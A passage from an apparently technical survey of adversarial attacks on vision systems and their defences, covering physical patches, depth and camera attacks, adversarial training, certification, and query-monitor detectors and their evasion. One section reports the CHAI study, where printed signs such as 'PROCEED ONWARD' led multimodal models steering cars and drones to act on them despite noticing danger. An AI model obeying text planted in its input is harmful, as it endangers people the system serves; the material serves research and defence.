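where ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel. The budget is now the area of the patch instead of ε. Averaging over scenes x as well as transformations gives a patch that does not depend on one background. Brown and colleagues introduced such patches in 2017, in *Adversarial Patch*.

Evtimov, Eykholt and colleagues applied the idea to road signs in the same year. They tried posters that covered a whole sign with a subtly altered copy, and stickers that covered only parts of it. The security writer Schneier reported in *Confusing Self-Driving Cars by Altering Road Signs* that the stickers could cause a stop sign to be classified as a 45 mph speed limit sign. A poster lets the attacker alter the whole surface, so each part needs to change less. Stickers are quicker to apply and can pass for graffiti. The researchers attacked their own classifiers,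 so the attacks would not necessarily work on the traffic-sign recognition in a commercial car, although Schneier described the result as confusing self-driving cars.

Earlier, in 2016, Sharif and colleagues printed patterned glasses frames that made a face-recognition model mistake the wearer for someone else. Glasses suit this attack because they sit in nearly the same place on every face, so the pattern has to work across fewer changes of position than a roadside sticker does. They also look ordinary to a guard. In a remote identity check, a fraudster may be able to replace the video feed instead. *AdvScene* (Yuan and Zhang, 2026) cites later work on clothing that hides its wearer from a person detector.

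### The range over which a patch works

A patch's success rate depends heavily on where the tester stands to take the photographs. Yuan and Zhang therefore measure a patch's "operational envelope", the set of viewing conditions under which it succeeds. Their method, AdvScene, has four steps:

1. Photograph a real scene from many positions and reconstruct it in 3D with Gaussian splatting, which represents the scene as a cloud of small coloured blobs.
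2. Choose one view, called the anchor, and compute a patch that works from there.
3. Attach the patch to the object's surface in the reconstruction, leaving everything else unchanged.
4. Render the scene from other positions and record where the attack succeeds.

They checked the renderings against real photographs in seven scenes, each containing an object such as a stop sign, a laptop or a book. They printed the patches, stuck them on the objects and took an average of about 305 photographs per scene. They then rendered the same views and compared the success rates. They also tried the usual shortcut of warping a flat picture of the patch and pasting it into the image.

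| Distance | Viewing angle | Photographs | Pasted patch | AdvScene |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 m | Under 15° | 63% | 50% | 59% |
| Under 1 m | 45° or more | 0% | 60% | 0% |
| 1–3 m | Under 15° | 61% | 44% | 64% |
| 1–3 m | 45° or more | 67% | 56% | 62% |
| Over 3 m | Under 15° | 25% | 14% | 42% |
| All views | All angles | 45% | 52% | 46% |

The pasted patch is a very poor predictor at close range and steep angles, where it keeps a clear pattern that a real camera would hardly see. Yuan and Zhang report 99.30% consistency for AdvScene, which they calculate as 100% minus the gap between the two overall averages (45.96% and 45.26%). This is not the share of individual photographs whose outcome the rendering predicted correctly, and errors in opposite directions partly cancel out in the averages. Beyond 3 m, AdvScene overestimated the danger by 15 to 17 percentage points.

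Yuan and Zhang then rendered 59 scenes from CO3D, a collection of objects filmed from all sides, and 28 street scenes with traffic signs, recorded by Waymo's cars. They varied nine aspects of the view, such as distance and camera direction, producing 2,457 views per scene. For attacks where the model might fail anyway, they subtracted its failure rate on the same view without a patch.

The attack succeeded most often near the anchor view, and success usually fell sharply as the camera moved away from it. Rolling the camera had little effect because it barely changes how much of the patch is visible. In the street scenes, moving the camera in one direction reduced success more than moving it in the other, since a car passes a sign on one side only. Larger patches worked more often but still failed at steep angles and unfavourable distances. The two detectors tested, YOLOv8 and RT-DETR, failed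 under different conditions, so a patch that hides a sign from both in one view may hide it from only one a few metres further on.

The rendered scenes also tested EOT. Patches computed without it had almost no effect away from the anchor view. Training with strong transformations considerably widened the range of views in which a patch worked, but making them stronger still brought no consistent gain. Nearly all the benefit came from geometric changes such as rotation, scaling and perspective. Training a patch only against blur, noise and compression left its success rate close to zero in most views.

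Yuan and Zhang found that penalizing colours that are hard to print made little difference. But they made that comparison with rendered patches, whose colours had not been distorted by printing, so it is weak evidence of how much the penalty would help a real patch.

The street results need the most caution. The photographs validated AdvScene for a targeted attack on one classifier, mainly within 3 m. The street scenes instead tested whether detectors missed signs altogether, and a car has to recognize a stop sign from much farther away. Yuan and Zhang also left out weather, shadows and motion blur, any of which could further narrow the conditions in which the attack works.

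### Text that a model obeys

Patches exploit patterns that mean nothing to people. Multimodal models such as GPT-4o can also read, which gives attackers a simpler option. In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) placed short written commands in view of multimodal models that were choosing actions for cars and drones.

The attacker in these tests cannot see the model's parameters but can query the model beforehand and knows the instructions its operator gave it. A second language model proposes phrases and learns from the ones that fail. An optimizer then picks the combination of phrase and colours that works best across a set of images. The wording matters most, but appearance can also decide whether an attack succeeds. In the drone-landing test on GPT-4o, good phrases in plain colours succeeded 25.5% of the time, and optimized colours raised this to 72.8%.

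| Test | What the model saw | GPT-4o | InternVL2.5 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| DriveLM, a driving agent | Real street photographs with the sign added digitally | 81.8% | 54.7% |
| Drone choosing a roof to land on | Simulator images | 72.8% | 66.4% |
| Drone searching for a police car | Simulator images | 92.0% | 92.5% |
| Small robot car, sign on the vehicle ahead | Photographs of a printed sign | 87.8% | 54.3% |
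| Small robot car, sign beside its path | Photographs of a printed sign | 92.5% | 42.1% |

The published figures are not fully consistent. UC Santa Cruz's *Misleading text in the physical world can hijack AI-enabled robots* (2026) gives an attack success rate of 68.1% for drone landing, and both the university and the paper's introduction give up to 95.5% for the police-car search.

InternVL's attack success rate also overstates the sign's effect, because the model sometimes chose the attacker's action with no sign present. On driving photographs that the optimizer had not used, it did so 33% of the time without a sign and 51% with one. For GPT-4o, the figures were 2% and 82%, so nearly all of the attack's success was due to the sign.

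Optimizing over many images helped here for the same reason as in EOT. A landing sign designed for one image worked 84% of the time on that image but only 48% of the time on new scenes. Signs designed for a set of images worked about 71% of the time on new scenes, almost as often as on the images they were designed for.

GPT-4o usually identified the danger in its explanations. In the robot-car test, it identified a possible collision but still output an instruction to proceed because a sign on the obstacle said "PROCEED ONWARD". Signs in Chinese, Spanish and a mixture of Spanish and English also worked, which could keep some bystanders from noticing the attack. Instructing the model to ignore all text would not be a good remedy, because a car has to obey a road worker's sign. Both models are now old, and these results don't show how current ones would respond.

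### Misleading the depth estimate

A stereo camera estimates distance by finding the same point in two pictures taken side by side. The more the point shifts between the pictures, the closer it is to the camera. In stripes and other repeated patterns, one part looks like the next, so the camera can match the wrong pair and get the distance wrong.

*Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (University of Florida, 2026) reports that even a small visual pattern could make an obstacle seem nearer or farther than it was. Sara Rampazzi's group found this weakness in both conventional depth algorithms and AI models. Rampazzi pointed out that ordinary fences can have the same effect, which makes this a safety problem even without an attacker. The announcement gives no success rates.

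A patch with a simple repeated pattern does not always work. In one example in *DepthVanish* (2025), such a patch left the depth estimate at 7.1 m for an object 7 m away, but a redesigned patch misled a commercial depth camera. *Cheating Stereo Matching in Full-scale* (2025) covered a 1:30 model car with a computed pattern and took 300 pairs of pictures with two phones. The car blended into the background in the resulting depth maps. Photographing a model car at close range avoids much of the loss of detail that would occur with a real car at driving distances.

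### Attacking the camera itself

Many cameras take several exposures of different lengths in quick succession and merge them to keep both bright and dark areas visible. This technique, high dynamic range (HDR) imaging, assumes that the light stays steady across the exposures. Domeke, Kühr and colleagues (2026) broke that assumption with pulsed light in *Lights, Camera, Attack*, without access to the camera or knowledge of its software.

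The outcome varied by camera. The pulses made half of an iPhone 16 Pro's frames and a third of a Wyze security camera's frames at least 80% darker than they were under a steady light of the same measured brightness. When the comparison was with irregular flashing instead, the iPhone's share fell to 25%, while the Wyze camera's hardly changed. The Wyze camera also switched on its own spotlight or infrared lamp in all ten trials with the pulses and in none with either of the other lights. Three other cameras mostly produced brighter pictures.

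HDR is probably not the whole explanation, because a camera running without it also lost at least half its image brightness in 27–30% of frames, though the image rarely went almost completely dark. The attack works best at night and at short range. In simulated daylight, it changed the output by less than about 8% even at the closest settings.

Heat sources can also make thermal cameras miss real obstacles or report false ones, according to the University of Florida's *Thermal cameras used in drones and robots can be tricked by heat* (2026). *Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth* (2026) describes how small scratches on a lens distort depth estimates. Unlike a roadside patch, the scratches stay with one vehicle wherever it goes, but the attacker has to touch its camera to make them.

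### From a wrong output to a wrong movement

Most of these percentages count wrong outputs from a model, such as a wrong label, a missing box or a wrong text command. They include the robot-car figures, for which Burbano and colleagues scored the commands the model gave for photographs. UC Santa Cruz also reports that printed signs overrode the car's navigation in a university building, but gives no rate.

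Burbano and colleagues measured the attack's effect on a drone's actions in a simulator, where the model chose where the drone landed. The drone always chose a clear roof over one covered in debris when there was no sign, but it landed on the debris-covered roof in 92% of runs when "Safe to land" was written there.

Two of the tests involved full-sized vehicles. In one, Rampazzi's group projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a car, and an autonomous vehicle's perception system estimated that part of the car was closer than it was. The university says the error was enough to trigger a response such as braking, but does not say how often the vehicle braked.

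Domeke and colleagues pointed their pulsed light at a camera running OpenPilot, a driver-assistance program, in a parked car. A traffic cone became at least 50% darker in 23% of frames, while a pedestrian and a speed-limit sign became brighter and were partly obscured by glare. OpenPilot's display normally showed a green path when the road was clear and a red one when an object blocked the way, but under the pulsed light it showed neither. The researchers could not see the program's internal decisions, and because the car was parked, they could not tell whether it would have braked.

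## Which defences make an image classifier harder to fool, and what do they cost?

Developers can retrain the classifier to resist small changes to an image, add processing steps before or after it, or monitor for attackers' queries. They design each defence against a particular kind of attacker, and its measured protection applies only to that kind.

### Adversarial training

Ordinary training looks for parameters θ that make the average loss on the training images small. Adversarial training asks for a small loss on the worst version of each image that the budget allows:

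minimize over θ: E_{(x,y)} [ max_{‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε} L(θ, x + δ, y) ].

The inner maximization is the white-box evasion attack, usually PGD. The outer minimization is ordinary training on whatever that attack produces. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) uses typical settings for the small images of the CIFAR-10 collection: ε = 8/255, a step size of 2/255 and ten attack steps. One training step then goes as follows:

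1. Draw a batch of labelled images, say 128.
2. Run ten steps of PGD on every image against the current parameters.
3. Compute the loss on the attacked images, using their true labels.
4. Compute the gradient of that loss with respect to θ, holding the attacked images fixed, and update θ.

Each PGD step needs one forward and one backward pass through the network, about as much computation as an ordinary training update. Training with ten attack steps per update therefore takes roughly eleven times the computation of ordinary training. The developer cannot reuse attacked images from earlier updates, because each update alters the model and therefore which image changes fool it.

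A linear classifier shows what this training does to a model. Let the label y be +1 or −1, so that the classifier is right when the margin y(w · x + b) is positive. The worst change within the budget lowers the margin by ε Σ_i |w_i|, and the inner problem has an exact solution:

max L = log(1 + exp(−[y(w · x + b) − ε Σ_i |w_i|])).

Training on the attacked loss penalises every weight the model uses. In the earlier example with 150,528 inputs, a mean weight of 0.001 and ε = 2/255, the penalty was 1.18. A pattern that changes each pixel by one brightness level can help an ordinary classifier if it covers thousands of pixels, but an attacker who can change each pixel by eight levels can reverse it. The hardened model therefore can't rely on such patterns, and it loses accuracy on images that can't be classified without them.

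Faster versions of adversarial training use one attack step instead of ten. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) compares both on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. At ε = 8/255, the single-step method N-FGSM reached 22.68% robust accuracy, slightly below the 23.78% for ten-step training. At 32/255, N-FGSM fell to zero, while ten-step training reached 4.13%. Single-step training can fail suddenly when the model learns to resist the one-step attack but not stronger ones.

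Training for longer does not always make a classifier harder to fool. In *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, a ResNet-18's robust accuracy on test images peaked just after the first cut in the learning rate, at epoch 100, and then fell as training continued. Developers therefore need attacked images outside the training set to decide which version of the model to keep.

### What robustness costs on ordinary images

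Papers on adversarial training normally report the clean and robust accuracy of the hardened model, but not how well an ordinary model would have done. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) adds that comparison for 186 models on RobustBench, a public leaderboard that measures robust accuracy with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks.

| Test and budget | Models | Mean clean accuracy | Mean robust accuracy | Mean loss against the same architecture | Most robust model, clean / robust |
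|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, maximum norm, 8/255 | 98 | 87.5% | 53.4% | 7.9 points | 93.6% / 75.3% |
| CIFAR-10, Euclidean norm, 0.5 | 20 | 91.8% | 76.4% | 4.0 points | 95.5% / 87.3% |
| CIFAR-100, maximum norm, 8/255 | 38 | 66.6% | 32.1% | 14.0 points | 75.1% / 44.8% |
| ImageNet, maximum norm, 4/255 | 30 | 73.1% | 46.7% | 8.5 points | 78.8% / 62.1% |

The best CIFAR-10 model still loses 18 points of accuracy under attack, even though the images are only 32 × 32 pixels and show one of just ten kinds of object. On ImageNet, the ten most robust models average 77.94% accuracy on unaltered images, 13 points below the best ordinary model.

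That 13-point gap overstates how much adversarial training itself reduces accuracy, because the best ordinary model, CoCa (91.0%), has a different architecture from the hardened ones. Comparing each hardened model with an ordinary model of the same architecture isolates the effect of the training better. The table uses only the models for which Bunzel had such a match, 41 of 98 in the first row and ten of 38 in the third. He took the ordinary accuracies from published papers and code collections, so differences in training recipes also affect the comparison.

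A hardened model's lower accuracy on untouched images affects its operator every day, whether or not anyone attacks. Suppose an ordinary ImageNet model classifies 81.6% of untouched images correctly and no attacked ones, while a hardened model has the average accuracies in the table. If all mistakes are equally harmful, the hardened model does better overall only when attackers tamper with more than about 15% of the images. If a mistake caused by an attacker does 100 times as much harm as an ordinary one, the break-even point drops to about 0.2%. An operator could therefore reasonably choose the hardened model for a filter that catches banned images and the ordinary one for a photo album.

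Researchers disagree about whether hardening a classifier must reduce its accuracy on clean images. Bunzel cites a 2019 analysis by Tsipras and colleagues, who argue that the trade-off is inherent, and a 2022 paper by Pang and colleagues, who argue that a better definition of robustness could reconcile it with accuracy. The accuracy gap has narrowed so far, with the mean clean accuracy of hardened ImageNet models rising from 62.6% for those published in 2019 to 77.4% for those published in 2024.

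The CIFAR-10 entries in VanillaBench also end in 2024. Later papers report gains, often on much smaller networks than the leaders use. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) adds a component to adversarially trained networks and raises a ResNet-18's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 by about five points, with a modest loss of clean accuracy. *Robust Alignment* (2026) compares methods on networks of similar size and lists SOVR, a 2023 method, at 81.9% clean and 49.4% robust accuracy, far below the 2024 leader. A gain on a small network may not carry over to a large one, so these results do not establish a new record.

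Adversarial training protects against a white-box attacker whose changes to an image stay within a stated limit. It also protects against weaker attackers under the same limit, such as those who transfer images from an ordinary surrogate model. The protection weakens as the changes get larger. In *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks*, ten-step training gave 46.95% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 and 11.48% at 32/255.

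Adversarial training can also fail against kinds of change that it didn't cover. Training under the maximum norm prepares a model for small changes to every pixel, but not for complete changes to a few pixels. *Auto-ART* (2026) reports that testing ten RobustBench models under three norms exposed failures that a score under one norm misses. Patches and written commands are even further from the changes used in this training.

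### Randomized smoothing and its certificate

A robust accuracy of 75% means that the attacks tried so far failed on 75% of the images. A better attack might succeed on some of those. Certified defences prove that no alteration to the image within a stated limit can change the label.

Randomized smoothing obtains such a proof for a classifier of any design. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, start from an ordinary classifier f and define a new classifier g by a vote over noisy copies of the image:

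g(x) = the class c that maximizes P(f(x + η) = c), where η ~ N(0, σ²I).

The noise η is Gaussian and independent for each pixel value, with standard deviation σ. Suppose there are two classes and f gives the winning class on a share p of the noisy copies, with p above one half. Then no change with a Euclidean length below

R = σ Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the label that g returns. Here Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, so Φ⁻¹(0.9) is the point with 90% of the distribution below it, about 1.28. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, R is 0.5 × 1.28 = 0.64.

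The proof asks how badly f could behave, given only that it returns the winning class on a share p of the noisy copies. When the attacker moves the image by δ, the whole cloud of noisy copies moves with it. The winning class loses most if the losing class occupies everything beyond a flat boundary at right angles to δ, on the side towards which the attacker moves. For the winning class to have a share p before the move, that boundary must lie σΦ⁻¹(p) away from x. After a move of length d, the winning share is still at least

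Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ),

which stays above one half as long as d is smaller than R. In the example, a change of length 0.3 can lower the winning share from 90% to no less than about 75%, so the vote still goes the same way.

With more than two classes, Cohen and colleagues use the radius R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)), where p_A and p_B are the shares of the leading class and the runner-up. They also prove that nobody can certify a larger radius from those shares alone.

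An operator cannot compute p exactly for a neural network and has to estimate it by running the classifier on many noisy copies of the image. The certificate uses a cautious lower limit for p, which depends on the number of copies. If 100 copies all receive the same label, the operator can be 99.9% confident only that p is above 0.933, which limits the radius to 0.75 when σ = 0.5. With 10,000 unanimous copies, the maximum radius rises to about 1.6. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) used 10,000 samples for each certified radius and ran its ImageNet experiments on 250 images. Choosing a label without a certificate takes fewer runs, but still many more than the single run of an ordinary classifier.

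Noise also removes detail that the classifier needs. Cohen and colleagues reported these results on ImageNet:

| Certified radius | Noise σ | Clean accuracy | Correct and certified at that radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 67% | 49% |
| 1.0 | 0.50 | 57% | 37% |
| 2.0 | 0.50 | 57% | 19% |
| 3.0 | 1.00 | 44% | 12% |

These radii are small when the attacker can change the whole image. With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, a change of length 0.64 can alter one value by 163 brightness levels, or 100 values by 16 levels each. Spread over all 150,528 values of a 224 × 224 colour image, it alters each by less than half a level. Changing every value by one level has a length of 1.52, and the maximum-norm budget of 4/255 permits lengths up to 6.1. The certificate in the example therefore covers almost none of the attacks in the earlier tests of commercial models. Those attacks might still fail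 against a smoothed classifier, but the proof gives no reason to expect it.

*An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) notes that Gaussian noise of equal strength on every pixel yields certificates only for a Euclidean ball, and that several papers find an inherent trade-off between accuracy and robustness for smoothed models. Rotating a photograph by a few degrees or sticking a patch on an object usually moves the image far outside the certified ball. The certificate also guarantees only that the label stays the same, not that it is correct.

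### Certificates against patches

A certificate against patches assumes a limit on the area the attacker may cover, rather than on how much the pixels change. One family of certificates takes a vote over the classifier's predictions on many partial views of the image, each showing only one narrow vertical band.

An image 224 pixels wide has 224 bands if a band 19 pixels wide starts at every column and wraps round at the edge. A patch 32 pixels wide can touch at most 32 + 19 − 1 = 50 of them. At worst, the attacker switches those bands' 50 votes from the right class to one other class, which cuts the right class's lead over it by 100. If the right class leads by more than 100 votes, no patch of that width can change the result.

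The drawback is that the classifier has to recognize objects from narrow strips and run once per strip. The certificate no longer holds if the attacker uses a wider patch or puts patches in two places. On the road, the patch's width in the image also depends on distance. A sticker 15 cm wide on the 75 cm sign described earlier would be about 6 pixels wide from 50 m away and 60 pixels wide from 5 m, so the certificate could stop holding as the car approached the sign.

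### Purifying the input

The purifiers described earlier try to remove the attacker's change before the image reaches the classifier. A diffusion purifier does this by adding noise and then removing it. It leaves some of the attack in place if it adds too little noise, and erases details that distinguish the classes if it adds too much. Purifiers are attractive mainly because a developer can put one in front of an existing classifier without retraining it, but every image then has to pass through a second network, often several times.

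Pairing a denoiser with a classifier can also cause errors, because the denoiser sometimes misjudges the noise and returns images unlike those the classifier trained on. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) trains the classifier on the most difficult of these misjudgements. This extra training raised certified accuracy on handwritten digits from 89.8% to 92.0% at a radius of 1.25. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* improved its certificates by denoising each image five times and taking a vote. Combining a denoiser with randomized smoothing, as both papers do, keeps the smoothing proof, which a purifier alone lacks.

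Without a proof, purification is easy to overrate. In a weak test, the attacker computes the change on the bare classifier and ignores the purifier. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) treats resistance to such attacks as necessary but not sufficient. A test that includes the purifier can also mislead, because random or very flat processing spoils the gradient that PGD follows. The adversarial images still exist, but PGD no longer finds them, a failure called gradient masking. *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024) describes networks with an added front end that kept about 80–90% accuracy under standard PGD, although attackers could break them completely by other means.

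An attacker who knows about the purifier optimizes the image against the purifier and the classifier together. The attacker does not need the exact purifier, since images that Wang and colleagues made using one diffusion purifier usually fooled the same classifier behind other purifiers.

Purification works best against attackers who make small changes and do not expect it. It offers little protection against large visible objects, because a reconstruction that preserves a real sign would tend to preserve a sticker or a written command too.

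### Combining several models

If an attack fits one model closely, other models may outvote it. Gao, Wen and Machida (2025), in *Robust and Safe Traffic Sign Recognition using N-version with Weighted Voting*, combined three networks of different design, AlexNet, VGG16 and EfficientNetB0. They compared a majority vote on the labels with a weighted sum of the probabilities,

label = the class j with the largest Σ_i w_i p_ij,

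where p_ij is the probability that model i gives to class j, and w_i is the weight of model i.

The weights depend on how dangerous each model's mistakes are. Gao and colleagues multiply the probability of each possible confusion between signs by its severity. Reading a 20 km/h limit as 70 counts heavily because the car may speed up. Confusing a school crossing with a cycle crossing counts for little because drivers should take care at both. Gao and colleagues report that the combined system kept its accuracy and safety score better than single models did under FGSM and PGD attacks.

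If an attack fools each of three models 20% of the time, and the failures are independent and the fooled models agree on the wrong label, a majority vote would be wrong about 10% of the time. Models trained on similar data tend to share some weaknesses, so the real benefit is smaller. An attacker who has all three models can also treat their weighted sum as one large classifier and run PGD on it. The defence mainly helps against an attacker who knows only one of the models, and it multiplies the compute needed by the number of models.

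A product can also make use of disagreement between models. When three models return three different signs, there is no majority, and the product can slow the car or send the photograph to a reviewer. An attacker who wants a particular wrong action then has to fool two models in the same way. Causing delays is easier, because the attacker only has to make the models disagree.

A developer can also mix an ordinary classifier with a hardened one to recover some of the lost accuracy. Among the CIFAR-10 models in the maximum-norm part of VanillaBench, MixedNUTS, a 2024 model of this kind, has the smallest accuracy gap from the best ordinary classifier, at 4.27 points.

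### Watching for near-duplicate queries

The score-based and label-only attacks described earlier send thousands of slightly different copies of one image. Ordinary customers rarely do this, so a service can look for the pattern of queries instead of trying to recognize the finished adversarial image. Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019) proposed keeping a history of past queries in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*. Their detector converts each image into a short vector, measures its average distance to the nearest vectors from the same account, and bans the account when the distance is too small.

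If a service keeps a separate query history for each account, an attacker can spread the search over several accounts, so *Blacklight* (2020) compares each query with those from all customers. It rounds pixel values to steps of 50 brightness levels, cuts the image into short runs of pixels and computes a hash of each run. A hash is a code that changes completely if any rounded value in the run changes. Small perturbations usually leave most rounded values unchanged, so near-copies share many hashes. Blacklight keeps 50 hashes per image and rejects a query when more than half match those of an earlier query. Comparing hashes is fast enough for a busy service.

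*Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (2023) reports that stateful defenses, which monitor queries to a model, had cut the success rate of the best black-box attacks to as low as 0%. Researchers have also proposed using them against attempts to copy a model.

A stricter threshold catches more of an attacker's probes but also rejects more harmless customers who happen to send similar pictures. Security cameras cause many of these false alarms. In *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality*, Lee, Fang and Chang (2026) gave Blacklight 100 sequences of harmless camera stills. With its recommended settings, it flagged all 100 in one test and 96 in another. When they tuned it to stop these false alarms, it caught only 53 and 41 of 100 attack sequences.

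### Attacks on the monitors, and the replies

Chen and colleagues also proposed query blinding, the first way round their own defence. The attacker rotates, shifts or rescales each probe so it no longer resembles the last one. This worked poorly against later monitors, because a transformation strong enough to hide the probe also makes the classifier's answer less useful to the attacker.

Feng, Fawaz and colleagues (2023), in *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure*, found a better way by noticing that every rejection gives away something about the monitor. Their strategy, OARS, adapts an existing attack in two stages:

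1. The attacker sends noisy copies of an image at different noise levels, counts the rejections, and uses binary search to find the smallest noise that mostly gets through.
2. The attacker runs the usual search with probes and steps of about that size. When the service rejects one, the attacker draws another at random and tries again.

The estimated direction becomes rougher because the probes lie further apart, but it remains good enough to follow. These are the results against Blacklight on ImageNet:

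| Attack | Output it needs | Success without OARS | Success with OARS | Mean queries when successful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NES, targeted | Probabilities | 0% | 100% | 10,551 |
| Square, untargeted | Probabilities | 0% | 84% | 173 |
| SurFree, untargeted | Label only | 0% | 93% | 1,006 |
| HSJA, targeted | Label only | 0% | 50% | 27,620 |
| Boundary, untargeted | Label only | 0% | 38% | 4,262 |

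Feng and colleagues tested four monitors. Against each monitor that rejects queries, at least one adapted attack succeeded at least 99% of the time on every dataset tested. The additional queries would cost between $1 and $18 on commercial services. Ordinary attacks, without OARS, succeeded against the monitor that bans accounts, using between 2 and 21 accounts. Making Blacklight's threshold stricter did not stop the adapted attacks.

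Other attacks exploit the hashing directly. Lee and colleagues change one pixel in every run by a full rounding step, which gives each run a new hash, so Blacklight treats two almost identical images as unrelated. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (2026) evades Blacklight by adding random noise to the direction of each probe.

Another defence is to judge whole sequences of queries. *Query Provenance Analysis* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) links each new query to the most similar earlier one and examines the resulting graph. An attack probes many times around one image, moves a step and probes again, so its graph branches and advances in a regular way. Larger noise weakens the links but does not remove this shape. In the paper's tests, OARS, an attack that adjusts its noise to the monitor it faces, succeeded 4.08% of the time, compared with 77.63% against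 Blacklight and 87.72% against PIHA, which both use hashing. The new monitor wrongly flagged 0.04% of harmless queries, which would be 4,000 a day on a service that receives ten million. OARS does not try to disguise the shape of its graph, as an attacker who knew about this defence would.

Lee and colleagues look at the order of the model's answers as well as the similarity of the images. During an attack, the probability of the original class tends to drift as the attacker makes progress. On a series of similar but unrelated pictures it should jump about. After a first phase has collected at least 15 similar queries, their second phase applies the Ljung–Box test, which computes

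Q = n(n + 2) Σ_k r_k² / (n − k),

where n is the number of answers and r_k is the correlation between answers k places apart. With 15 answers and one lag, a correlation of 0.6 gives Q = 6.6 and a p-value near 0.01, below their threshold of 0.025. A correlation of 0.2 gives Q = 0.7 and no alarm. The two phases together caught all 100 attack sequences on each dataset and flagged none of the harmless ones, including the camera stills. A fixed camera at dusk might produce a drift of its own, however, and an attacker could send each batch of probes in random order to weaken the correlation.

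Lee and colleagues have weaker evidence that the defence stops OARS. They ran OARS on 20 images from each dataset, against the first phase alone, and it never succeeded within 50,000 queries. But on CIFAR-10 their version of OARS also failed every time against Blacklight, where Feng and colleagues reported success rates of 82% and 98% with the same two underlying attacks and only a few thousand queries. The models and settings differed, so the comparison is not exact, but it suggests that Lee and colleagues tested a weaker version of OARS than the one that broke Blacklight.

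All these monitors are meant to catch an attacker who has to learn from the target's answers. They can't detect one who prepares an image on a surrogate model and sends it once, because a single query has no near-duplicates. They also need a central service that receives every query. If the classifier runs inside a camera, an attacker can buy one and query it as often as they like, and the manufacturer will have no log to inspect.

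## How is a single model's robustness tested, and when is the result wrong?

To test a classifier, an engineer attacks a set of labelled images within a stated budget and reports the robust accuracy. Call it R_A for an attack A, and let R* be the accuracy that would remain against the best possible attack with the same budget. For every attack,

R* ≤ R_A.

Reported robust accuracy is therefore only an upper bound, and a weak attack gives a flattering one.

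Running several attacks tightens the upper bound on R*, if an image counts as robust only when all of them fail. If 600 of 1,000 images survive one attack, 550 survive another and 480 survive both, the engineer should report 48%. A certificate like the one from randomized smoothing gives a lower bound, so R* lies between the certified accuracy and the accuracy under attack. Certificates also need checking. *Auto-ART* cites a benchmark that revealed bugs in three established verifiers, the programs that compute such guarantees.

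### How a defence can hide its gradients

Suppose a developer rounds every pixel value to the nearest multiple of 16 before passing an image to a classifier. A very small change to a pixel almost never changes the rounded value, so the gradient of the loss is zero almost everywhere, which is clearly gradient masking. But raising a pixel from 103 to 105 changes its rounded value from 96 to 112, so an attacker who can shift each pixel by up to eight brightness levels can still change much of what the classifier receives.

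In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) call gradients "obfuscated" when a defence's design hides them. They found three causes of this and a way to get around each.

Steps such as rounding have no useful gradient. The attacker runs the real filter g when computing the model's answer, but treats it as if it did nothing when computing the gradient:

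∇_x f(g(x)) ≈ ∇f, evaluated at the filtered image g(x).

This works because such a filter returns nearly the same image it received. For other steps, the attacker substitutes a smooth function that behaves similarly. Each gradient is slightly wrong, so the attack often needs more iterations. The attacker must keep the real step when computing the model's output, because replacing it there too made the attack much weaker or useless.

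Defences that use randomness give a different gradient on every run, so the attacker averages the gradient over many runs, as in the EOT method for printed objects. Defences that run a network repeatedly, feeding each output back in, can make the gradient shrink to almost zero or grow extremely large. Against these, the attacker searches only among images that the repeated processing would leave unchanged, and can then skip that processing when computing the gradient.

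Athalye and colleagues list five signs that a test has run into hidden gradients:

- A one-step attack succeeds more often than an attack with many steps.
- A black-box attack succeeds more often than a white-box attack.
- An attack with no limit on the change fails on some images.
- Random sampling within the budget, with 100,000 tries or more, finds adversarial images where the gradient attack finds none.
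- A larger budget does not raise the success rate.

The check with an unbounded attack is easy to run. If pixel values go from 0 to 1 and ε is 0.5, an attacker can turn every image into the same uniform grey. A classifier with ten equally common classes can then be right on at most 10% of the images, so a reported robust accuracy of 40% at that ε means the attack is faulty. Passing all five checks does not prove robustness, because some hidden gradients may produce none of these signs.

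### The broken defences of 2018 and 2020

Athalye and colleagues examined nine uncertified defences from papers accepted at ICLR 2018, a machine-learning conference. All nine papers claimed high robustness to adaptive white-box attacks. Seven of the defences relied on obfuscated gradients. New attacks, kept within the budgets set in the papers, broke six of the seven completely, reducing accuracy to between 0% and 9%, and broke the other partly, reducing it to 55%. Some of the papers had combined their defence with adversarial training, but these figures are for the defence alone.

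Both defences without obfuscated gradients were forms of adversarial training. Madry and colleagues' version kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a budget of about 8/255, and the attacks did not contradict the claims made for it.

In 2020, Tramèr and colleagues broke another thirteen defences. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) reports that later analysis has shown more than thirty peer-reviewed defences to be ineffective. It adds that researchers rarely consider breaking a single defence worth publishing, so attack papers tend to break many at once. A defence with no published break may therefore never have been seriously attacked.

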